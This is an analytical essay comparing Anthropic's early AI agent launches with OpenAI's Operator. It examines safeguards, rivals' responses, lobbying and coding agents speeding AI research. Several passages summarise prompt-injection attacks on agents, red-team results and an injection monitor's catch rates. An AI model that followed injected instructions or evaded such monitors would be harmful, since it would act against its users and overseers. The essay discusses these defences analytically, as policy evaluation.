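The argument for early release is harder to make because OpenAI had the same kind of agent and reportedly delayed it over the same worry, prompt injection. *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (The Decoder, 2024) describes the delay in a January 2025 update, citing The Information. By then, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, and said that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. According to Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, other OpenAI employees were surprised by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, because it had acknowledged the danger and then mainly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

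The length of the delay is unknown. According to NDTV, OpenAI told its staff in mid-November 2024 that Operator would come out in January, and OpenAI met that date. Any postponement therefore either happened before the staff meeting or was the choice of the January date itself. Zaremba was also speaking about a competitor that had just beaten OpenAI to market. The complaint about "hate" is that people judge the two companies by different standards, and it could be fair even if Anthropic's release did no harm.

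The factual part of the criticism is easier to check, because both companies described what they had in place on the first day.

| | Computer use, October 2024 | Operator, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers, through the API | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| Where the agent worked | A machine supplied by the developer, with a sample container from Anthropic | A remote browser |
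| Approval of consequential actions | Left to the developer | Built in; Operator asked in 92% of the test cases that called for it |
| Off-limits tasks | Claude was steered away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government sites | Operator refused tasks such as bank transfers and stock trades; 94% refused in tests |
| Supervision | Left to the developer | On sensitive sites such as e-mail, Operator paused if the user looked away |
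| Prompt injection | Advice to developers | Training, plus a monitor that paused the agent; it caught 76 of 77 test attacks |
| Misuse | Classifiers, with extra monitoring of election-related requests | Blocked websites, automated and human review |

According to the blog post *Why OpenAI is Delaying AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic advised developers to run the agent in a virtual machine with few privileges, keep sensitive data away from it and let it reach only approved sites. In the notes that came with its sample code, Anthropic also told developers to have a person confirm important decisions. A developer who followed all of this advice would have been fairly well protected. But Anthropic could not make anyone follow it, whereas Operator subscribers got the protection without reading anything.

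Part of the difference comes from the customers, since programmers can set up a virtual machine and most of Operator's subscribers can't. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's release to developers in March 2025. OpenAI also recommended isolated environments and supplied a container for that release, and it warned that the model was not yet reliable outside a browser. But it kept Operator's automated checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, and admitted only selected developers. Anthropic's launch still had fewer safeguards, which supports Zaremba's point.

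Operator's history is also evidence against the idea that faults show only in use, because OpenAI found faults and reduced them before releasing the agent to paying customers. OpenAI gave the agent 100 typical tasks with no safeguards and counted 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or potentially serious, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. It found that having the agent ask for confirmation removed about 90% of this risk. Red-teamers from twenty countries also attacked the agent, often on mock websites to avoid real damage. On 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, the model's failure rate fell from 62% with no safeguards to 23%. After one session of attacks, OpenAI raised the share of injections that its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day.

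OpenAI still expected to learn from releasing Operator, which it called a research preview, and it conceded that its testers, who had to avoid real harm, might have missed the worst cases. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* quotes the company as saying that "no system is flawless" and that wider access would wait until it was confident of safety at scale. OpenAI says its next agent, ChatGPT agent, built on the controls from that preview. Both companies accepted that they could learn some things only by releasing, but they differed over how much protection to build first. OpenAI did its additional work and still launched three months after Anthropic, when the model was well short of dangerous by either company's standards. Anthropic could probably have built confirmations and an injection monitor in a similar time and still released during the low-stakes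 period. The low-stakes argument therefore supports releasing agents before models become dangerous, but not before the obvious safeguards are ready.

Those three months may have caused very little harm. The best-known attack on the beta from that time, Rehberger's, was a demonstration with no victim, and the agent was too slow and clumsy for people to trust it with much. This supports Anthropic's judgement about the stakes, but it also limits what the company can have learned from real attackers.

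### The effect on rivals

The argument so far weighs the harm from one company's model now against the harm from the same company's model later, without considering competitors. But competitors also learn from an early release that the product is possible and that customers want it. The day after the computer use launch, The Information's newsletter carried the headline "Anthropic Pulls Ahead in the AI Agent Race". If rivals respond by hurrying, dangerous models may arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn from early releases.

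Suppose a company releases an agent *e* months earlier than it otherwise would, and the launch leads the industry to reach dangerous models *a* months earlier. The time available for learning at low stakes then changes by *e* − *a* months. Anthropic launched its agent three months before OpenAI released Operator. Compared with waiting until then, the launch added learning time only if it brought dangerous models forward by less than three months. If it brought them forward by six, everyone lost three months of the low-stakes learning that was supposed to justify the launch. Anthropic's 2024 post does not mention this problem or estimate *a*, which is odd for a company that had held back its first Claude in 2022 rather than release it well ahead of its rivals.

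Anthropic's defenders could reply that its rivals were already building agents. OpenAI had been working towards one for years, and only three weeks after Anthropic's launch it could give its staff a release date. Three weeks is long enough to bring a date forward, but too short to build an agent, recruit testers in twenty countries and train a monitor. Google's project was similarly far along. Releasing an agent sooner also doesn't necessarily mean that a rival will finish its next model sooner. If the launch only led OpenAI and Google to release agents built on 2024 models, those agents' faults also came to light while the models were weak, and *a* was close to zero.

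This reply is fairly strong for computer use in October 2024, when the rival products were nearly ready. But it depends on treating the agent and the model as separate, and they are only partly separate. OpenAI trained Operator's model specifically to use a computer, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company that expects to sell agents has a reason to do more of that training and to spend more on the underlying models.

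## The argument that only a leader can shape how agents are built

An early launch that leaves everyone less time to learn could still be worthwhile if it changed how rivals build their agents. This is the main defence of Anthropic's strategy, and unlike the low-stakes argument, it also covers products that run on the company's strongest models. Dario Amodei restated it in October 2026 in a public reply to a critic, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, Amodei wrote, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He said he had learned repeatedly that this race to the top works far better when the company setting the example is a frontier developer.

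For that to justify a launch, four premises have to hold:

1. Rivals copy good practice when they can see it.
2. They copy a leader more than they copy a follower.
3. A careful company in the lead will keep paying for good practice, even when it costs customers or time.
4. The improvement in rivals' conduct is worth more than the harm the company does by competing with them.

The second premise makes this an argument for leading, since the first alone would support a small lab that published excellent safeguards for a mediocre agent. Suppose rivals adopt 30% of the practices that a close follower introduces and 40% of those that a leader introduces. The lead then adds ten percentage points, though it is easy to credit it with all forty. Judging the fourth premise therefore means weighing those ten points against all the harm done by moving from second place to first.

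### How a leader could change what rivals do

One way a leader can shape how agents are built is by changing what customers expect. A bank that has bought a coding agent with a sandbox will probably ask the next supplier for one too, and a supplier without one may lose the sale. The company with the most customers has the most influence over what buyers regard as standard. But buyers don't always want more safety. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and many would presumably like fewer, so a rival could also win customers by interrupting them less.

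Rivals can also copy a product directly, since they can install it and see how it works. Codex CLI, which resembles Claude Code, may be an example. This kind of copying favours visible features such as confirmation screens, because rivals can't imitate a monitoring system they have never seen or an unannounced decision by Anthropic not to build a risky feature. A company that copies the leader's sandbox may also copy its mode for running unattended.

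Hiring matters because many skilled researchers worry about AI and can choose their employer. If they prefer the careful leader, other labs have to improve their safety work to attract them. Researchers who change jobs also take their methods with them. But if one lab hires most of the worried researchers, its rivals could be left with fewer employees arguing for caution. Such employees also don't always keep supporting their lab's strategy. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

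Published methods can spread even to rivals who dislike the publisher. The case for leading is that some safety research needs frontier models to work on, as Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The clearest example of rivals adopting one of Anthropic's agent designs is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google followed in April. Their adoption is easy to verify because the protocol has a name and a public specification. But it is mainly a convenience for developers, and it makes agents more powerful by giving them more tools. It also spread while ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, so Anthropic didn't need to be the biggest company for its design to become a standard.

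The last route, credibility with lawmakers, is the only one that reaches rivals that don't want to improve, because laws bind them anyway. Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, it would lose its credibility on risk. Even CA23 (2026), who attacks the company's plans at length in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

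The best example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major lab to back it, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's willingness to speak up may have mattered more here than its position in the lead, since OpenAI was larger and better known, and its support would have carried at least as much weight.

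Anthropic's later lobbying went less well. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

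Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court procedure as a guard against government abuse. He also said the company would rewrite the language on state law to clarify that states could still regulate matters such as a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a dangerous model must be taken down before the legal argument takes place, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

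The episode shows a conflict of interest in this route. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser. An adviser that sells the product it advises on will sometimes recommend rules that suit its business, and lawmakers may therefore discount everything it tells them. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, was describing the reception of Amodei's proposals outside the company as chilly.

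Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has described Anthropic's strategy as a scouting party. In this comparison, the value of leading lies in the information a lab gathers for others, whereas the race to the top relies mainly on the example the lab sets. Other labs can use the information to avoid dangers even if they think poorly of the lab that gathered it. Anthropic's reports on the hackers who used Claude Code fit this picture well, since every company that sells a coding agent can learn from the reports. But scouting is useful only if the leading lab reports bad news honestly and the other labs can still change course. Rivals that learn about the dangers from a launch also learn that such a product is workable, and in a race they may act on that before they have absorbed the warnings.

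### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

The leaked bill prompted Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, to ask publicly what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine things from the past year that fit poorly with its reputation. Amodei answered at length, thanked Calvin for scrutinising the company and agreed that some of the nine were mistakes. Readers can match the charges with the answers in Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

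| Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; $500 billion in deals for computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, which predates his call for the industry to pace the frontier |
| A revised scaling policy without unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on models used inside the company | Changes that the company needed for flexibility |
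| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei conceded the items about what Anthropic had told other people, but defended those about what it was building and how it governed itself. The concession is narrower than it first appears. The remark about second place, for instance, is a blunt version of the second premise, which Amodei stood by in the same reply.

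His answer to the first four charges is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's basic theory of change, under which the company has to be at the frontier. If so, the chips, the computing deals and the automated research are part of what the race to the top requires, and they belong among the harms in the fourth premise even if they are also ordinary business.

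Against Calvin's list Amodei set one of his own, made up of choices that had cost Anthropic money or political goodwill:

- support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular;
- strict safeguards against biological misuse, which also block some legitimate requests;
- the delayed release of its Mythos model;
- an essay calling for stronger regulation of AI;
- a clash with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude;
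- support for export controls on advanced chips;
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- long public reports on its models' risks;
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its values than its statements are, because a company that only wanted to look careful would give up less. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced its decision in several cases. The list therefore supports the third premise, that a careful leader will make sacrifices.

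It gives much less support to the first, because a race to the top requires rivals to follow, and on several of these items they didn't. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to. The Pentagon dispute is more mixed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government threatened to cut it off. Transformer reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have the same red lines but still hoped to negotiate a deal. It also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that Anthropic was exposed to the threat only because it had built the infrastructure to handle classified work, and that "everyone else is taking notes". Rivals who watch a company do the right thing also see the consequences, and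 some will conclude that they should avoid the same position.

Amodei's list also omits sandboxes, approvals and the other choices that determine what an agent may do on a user's computer. Most of it is about which models Anthropic releases, whom it sells to and what laws it supports. Even so, Anthropic may well have made sacrifices for good practice in agent design.

### Zarkesh's letter

A month later, a former Anthropic employee disputed the third premise, drawing on experience at the company. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, the month of the computer use launch, to train models through reinforcement learning to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Zarkesh explains leaving about three months earlier, partly out of doubt that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

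The letter starts by granting that the founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. But Zarkesh argues that if such people believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they can conclude that keeping it ahead is itself good, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to preserve its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for a decision that risked Anthropic falling behind.

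This is a particular problem for the race to the top, because its second and third premises are in tension. The second makes the lead valuable for safety, and the more valuable the lead is, the more safety it seems reasonable to give up to keep it. That makes the third premise less reliable. A company that wanted only profit would face the same commercial pressure, but its staff would at least recognise it as commercial. Thompson (2026) had made a similar point in June from a business analyst's perspective in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

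Zarkesh supports the argument by describing how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then settled on staying near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to think that pushing progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, was desirable. Its safety policies also weakened. Zarkesh cites the removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally and the reversal of its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store business customers' data. Stored data presumably helps a company spot misuse, as monitoring helped Anthropic spot the hackers of 2025, so customers' expectations seem to have worked against a safeguard.

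The middle stage of this history is open to dispute. One Anthropic employee, who had tried to understand the strategy before joining, never took it as a promise not to advance the state of the art. The employee recalls that the company intended to think carefully about when to release models and to develop capabilities for safety research. But Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 fits Zarkesh's version. Whether or not anyone broke a promise, Anthropic once waited for others to catch up and now argues that it has to lead.

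The letter also argues that Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting its rivals, because it justifies pushing the frontier by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. If it judged OpenAI more charitably, its own acceleration would be harder to defend on safety grounds. Zarkesh thinks individuals are prone to similar motivated reasoning, since people who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh admits to having underestimated this until after leaving.

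Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Labs guard these figures because they reveal how fast their models are improving. Sharing them could help labs agree on a pace of development, and OpenAI released its own without any assurance that others would do the same. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, Zarkesh complained that Amodei had given the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, and argued that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. If rivals regard Anthropic as hostile, they may resist a good idea because it came from Anthropic, which would cast doubt on even the first premise.

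Zarkesh doesn't claim that OpenAI had pure motives. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI may expect a pacing rule based on these figures to favour it, and that the figures are only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. A defender of Anthropic can add that having an incentive to distrust someone doesn't make the distrust mistaken. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and had reasons for leaving. A fair test would be whether Anthropic's objections to a rival's proposal would still seem good if a friendly lab had made the same proposal.

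The best reply to the charge about compromise is in the letter. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These choices are stronger evidence than most of those on Amodei's list. Giving away stock or turning down Chinese customers costs Anthropic money but lets it keep the best model, whereas delaying a training run could cause it to lose that lead. Zarkesh describes these sacrifices as recent, so the earlier pattern may be changing. They are also very hard to explain if the company will never risk falling behind.

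Kaplan replies instead that withholding a model does little good if other companies release equally dangerous ones. This may be true of any single model, but it lowers the standard, because the race to the top was supposed to make the other companies better and Kaplan here treats their behaviour as fixed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), a prominent critic of all the frontier labs, draws the opposite lesson from the same situation. He is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone's life because one could do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

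Vendrov suggests a way the third premise could be half true. He thinks that Anthropic accumulates power under the constraint of being seen as good by its staff, the public and history, and that it makes serious sacrifices to meet that constraint. Such a company would put a lot into good practices that people can see, but would be less reliable about those nobody sees. This would matter a great deal for internal safeguards, such as controls on agents the company runs for its own research, but little for imitation, which depends on visibility anyway.

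### Judging whether a leader changed a rival's decision

Arguments about influence usually rest on a sequence in which Anthropic did something and a rival then did something like it. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Did the leader act first?
2. Is the rival's practice similar in its details, beyond a shared label?
3. Is there a record of influence, such as a citation, a statement by the people who made the decision or a document from the time?
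4. Would another cause explain the rival's decision just as well?

Defenders' best example is the spread of frontier safety policies, in which developers say which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find any.

Anthropic did publish a safety framework before the other large labs, releasing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025.

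The early documents also closely resemble each other. All three set thresholds for dangerous abilities, schedule tests to detect them and tie stronger safeguards to the results. But Anthropic assigned one safety level to a whole model, while OpenAI graded each type of risk separately and Google DeepMind defined critical levels for each domain. The common structure is specific enough that three teams are unlikely to have arrived at it without any contact.

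There is less evidence of influence. Google DeepMind's framework acknowledged the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", to which Anthropic and others had contributed. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing its own. Five weeks would be enough time to react, but OpenAI could equally have started the work earlier. CA23 grants that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. This concession deserves some weight because it comes from a hostile critic, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

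There were other causes. Holden Karnofsky, whom Transformer names as one of the originators of the idea, was not an Anthropic employee at the time, and the testing group now called METR promoted such policies to the whole industry. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies, including on responsible scaling. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in February 2025. That promise explains almost exactly when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs. California's SB 53 has since legally required the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

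Anthropic probably sped up OpenAI's policy, perhaps by a few months, and helped shape Google DeepMind's. The Seoul promise better explains the policies that companies published in 2025. Anthropic contributed to those by showing governments that a working policy could exist, which was useful because governments could hardly have asked for something no company had tried.

But Anthropic was not the leader in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest model available and Claude was close behind. So the best example of the race to the top comes from a period when Anthropic was trying to stay near the frontier. It supports the first premise and counts against the second, at least in its strong form, that safety is impossible from second place. A lab probably has to be close enough to the front for its rivals and governments to take it seriously, but nothing in this case suggests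 that it also has to be ahead.

If rivals do copy Anthropic, they can also copy its moves toward weaker commitments. Kaplan told Transformer that Anthropic had hoped its original policy would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this hadn't happened by early 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 requires companies to publish a policy but doesn't require them to stop under any circumstances. According to Calvin, Anthropic was also the first company to supplement its scaling policy with a weaker compliance document.

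## The argument that the launches sped up the race

A rival that can copy Anthropic's safeguards can also copy its decision to build agents. Critics say that OpenAI and Google did so, and that both moved faster than they otherwise would have. A launch could speed up rivals in four ways:

- It shows that customers will pay for the product.
- It leads rivals to move staff and computing power into similar work.
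- It earns money that pays for larger models.
- If the product writes code, AI researchers can use it to do their own work faster.

Proof of demand and tools that make research faster need separate evidence because they speed up different things. Proof of demand might bring a rival's product forward by a few months without changing when its next model arrives, while a tool that makes research faster brings forward every later model.

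### Demand for agents

If a rival changed its budget or product plan after seeing Anthropic's sales, that would be good evidence that a launch had revealed demand. No such change has become public in the case of computer use. This is unsurprising, because the 2024 beta failed most of its test tasks and few people can have depended on it.

Claude Code had paying customers. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) reports that almost all the programmers among about twenty company founders at a January 2026 dinner used Claude Code. Founders who go to dinners about the future of AI adopt tools early, so revenue is a better guide to demand. In March 2026, a WIRED account based on more than 30 interviews put Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion and that of OpenAI's Codex at about $1 billion. An annualized figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so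 Claude Code was earning roughly $208 million a month and Codex $83 million.

OpenAI had noticed Claude Code's success by February 2026. When it presented a desktop app for Codex that month, Sam Altman joined the press call, which he seldom does, according to Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*. When a reporter on the call said Claude Code was having its "ChatGPT moment", Altman answered that more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month and that usage had grown twentyfold since August. Days later OpenAI ran a Super Bowl ad for Codex, though viewers might have expected one for ChatGPT.

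The app is weaker evidence of a reaction than its timing suggests. Fortune (2026) compared it with Anthropic's Cowork, which had come out only weeks before. But in Every's *Transcript* of an interview with two of the app's makers, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, says OpenAI decided to release it after it became very popular with the company's own staff. The release could still have been partly a reaction, since a company may build a tool for itself and then hurry to sell it.

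OpenAI also believed in the market before Claude Code had earned much revenue. It tried to buy Windsurf, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, for $3 billion. *Your Robot Dev Team* reported the negotiations in May 2025, when Claude Code was just leaving its limited preview. That three-month-old preview was too new to explain an offer that large. Windsurf and Cursor had their own customers, who had already shown that programmers would pay. Anthropic deserves some of the credit or blame for that too, because it supplied models to Cursor, but it would have had that influence without selling an agent.

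OpenAI already knew there was a market for coding agents, but it probably learned from Claude Code how large that market was and that many programmers would give an agent whole tasks from the command line.

### OpenAI's response

To show that a launch pulled staff and computing power towards agents, one would want dated reassignments, a statement from the people who ordered them that Anthropic was the reason, and some idea of what the staff would have done instead. There is a fair amount of evidence of the first two for OpenAI.

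WIRED reported that OpenAI formed a "sprint team" for coding agents in March 2025, within weeks of Claude Code's preview. An engineer who took part described the work in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info), written after leaving the company. Two teams merged, somewhat chaotically, and built a new version of Codex in seven weeks from the first line of code. On 16 May 2025, OpenAI released this agent, which works in its own remote environment and returns a proposed change. It is separate from Codex CLI, the command-line tool released that April. When the team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date, two arrived the next day. The engineer worked until eleven or midnight most nights and through most weekends "because every week counted".

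The same sources also give the best evidence that Anthropic didn't start the race. According to WIRED, several groups at OpenAI were already building coding agents by December 2024 and had a working demonstration. The engineer recalls three or four prototypes, and says OpenAI set its goal of launching a coding agent in 2025 in November 2024, three months before anyone outside Anthropic could try Claude Code. He attributes the pressure OpenAI felt in February to how good the models had become at coding and to an "explosion of vibe-coding tools", which let people make software by describing what they want. He mentions Claude Code only as a contrast in design, though he does say that OpenAI watched Anthropic, Google and Meta closely.

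The sprint was also small, with a team of about eight engineers, four researchers and five other people in a company of more than 3,000. If Claude Code's preview caused the merger, it moved about half a percent of OpenAI's staff, and most of those people were probably already working on coding agents.

OpenAI's response in the spring of 2026 was much stronger. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not afford to be "distracted by side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which takes the remarks from The Wall Street Journal, adds that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing lower-priority work to cut. Simo said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red". The company had spread its work across a video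 generator, a browser, hardware and shopping, while Anthropic won business customers largely with Claude Code and Cowork.

This is very direct evidence of influence, because an executive with authority over the decision names the competitor and the reason. Two things limit what it proves about the launches. First, Simo was reacting to a year of commercial success, and Anthropic might have had much the same success if it had released Claude Code a few months after OpenAI's agent. Second, the staff and chips came from other projects, including a video app that was set back as a result, so total effort need not have risen. The shift is still bad news for anyone worried about dangerous AI, because better coding agents, unlike a social feed of generated videos, help to build the next model.

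### Google's response

Google's most urgent response to Claude Code came well after it released Gemini CLI. Google DeepMind, its AI lab, formed what The Information called a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models. According to Android Authority, DeepMind's engineers thought the latest models in Claude Code were better at coding than Gemini. Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a leaked memo that the company had to "turn our models into primary developers".

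Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* attributes the pressure on Google to Anthropic's recent model releases. This suggests that the quality of the models mattered more than the invention of the product. Google's programmers would have seen much the same gap if they had compared Gemini with an equally strong Claude inside Cursor.

Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind must move faster. He also used his informal power as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement. In August DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside for his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and managers told staff that some non-technical teams would move from the laboratory into the parent company.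 DeepMind used to encourage side projects, but its staff were now plainly expected to catch up.

Brin had done something similar in 2022, when ChatGPT alarmed Google, so he did not need Anthropic's example to treat a rival's success as an emergency. By August, Google had postponed its new flagship Gemini by two months because internal tests showed the model still behind its rivals in areas such as coding. If Google would have shipped the same model in June without stronger competition, then competition delayed that release by two months, even though the effort behind it increased. Urgency also doesn't always produce speed. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) that scarce computing power and disagreements among Gemini's several leaders had left coding short of resources.

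### Revenue for larger models

The revenue argument is that Claude Code's customers pay for the chips Anthropic uses to train its next model, and that rivals must then spend more to keep up. Testing this would require knowing how much of the training budget comes from agents and whether the money would have reached an AI company anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published accounts that show how much of their training spending comes from agent revenue.

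Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic included $500 billion in deals for computing power. At the rate WIRED reported, Claude Code would take 200 years to earn that sum, before subtracting any costs. The revenue has grown since, and the deals run over years, but the gap is too large for current sales to pay for the chips. Investors and suppliers are paying because they expect sales to keep rising steeply. Agent revenue therefore matters mostly because it helps the companies raise money from others. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a product with billions in sales makes that easier.

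Selling agents also takes computing power away from training, because an agent that runs for hours uses a lot of it and a chip can't serve a customer and train a model at the same time. The engineer at calv.info writes that nearly every other expense at OpenAI was negligible next to the cost of chips, and that one niche feature of Codex cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of Segment, the software company where he had worked before. Cai reports that Google's cloud division, which serves customers, and DeepMind, which does research, had also been at odds over the company's limited supply of AI chips.

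Only part of Claude Code's revenue was new money that the industry could spend on larger models. If Anthropic had stayed out of the market, many of its customers would have bought Codex or Cursor. A subscription that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds nothing to the industry's funds, though it does keep a third strong competitor in the race. The share that was new spending is probably substantial, given how heavily some programmers spent on the tool, but nobody has measured it.

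### Coding agents in AI research

Critics worry most about the last mechanism because it could reinforce itself. AI research consists largely of writing and running software. If a coding agent speeds up that work, the next model arrives sooner and makes a better coding agent.

Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals. Its *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into three periods: people first wrote all the code, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote less than 5% of the company's code before Claude Code's preview and 80% afterwards. Engineers delivered eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though The Decoder cautions that the real gain in productivity is unclear. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its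 AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). That share of the tasks may account for much more or much less than a quarter of the progress, depending on which tasks Claude gets.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. An employee told a forum run by OpenAI that more than 92% of its technical staff use Codex, and that those who do get about 70% more changes accepted into the company's code. Some of that gap must exist because the busiest engineers are the keenest users. An OpenAI team built an internal product with no hand-written code and estimated that it took a tenth of the usual time, although progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. Those examples involve software engineering, but Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Karel D'Oosterlinck, who uses Codex for research. He has it read his colleagues' discussions, collect useful changes from their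 experimental code, set up his experiment and choose many of its settings.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic study from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, but the computing cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, and nine agents can work 800 hours in under four days. The task had a clear numerical score, which suits agents, but many research questions have no such score. It was also safety research, so the same speed-up can help people trying to make AI safe.

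If writing code takes up a share *s* of a research project's time, and agents make that part *f* times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*) times as fast as before. If coding is 30% of the work and agents make it eight times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.36. If coding is half the work, the factor is 1.78. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed in that second case, because people would still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try. Both estimates are probably too high for 2026, since producing eight times as much code is not the same as coding eight times as fast. But they will become too low as agents take over the rest of the work, and the nine agents above were already doing some of it.

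So agents do speed up AI research, but it doesn't follow that launching them does, because a lab can use an agent internally without selling it. Anthropic's engineers could have used Claude Code for years without selling it to anyone, and OpenAI's staff were using internal coding tools "to great effect" by February 2025. A launch adds to the effect indirectly, through revenue, lessons from users, and the example it sets for other labs. The clearest case of the last is Google, which wants coding models trained on its own code for internal use, partly because it has seen what Claude Code can do.

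### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's public protest in September 2026 centred on the wish to automate AI research. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

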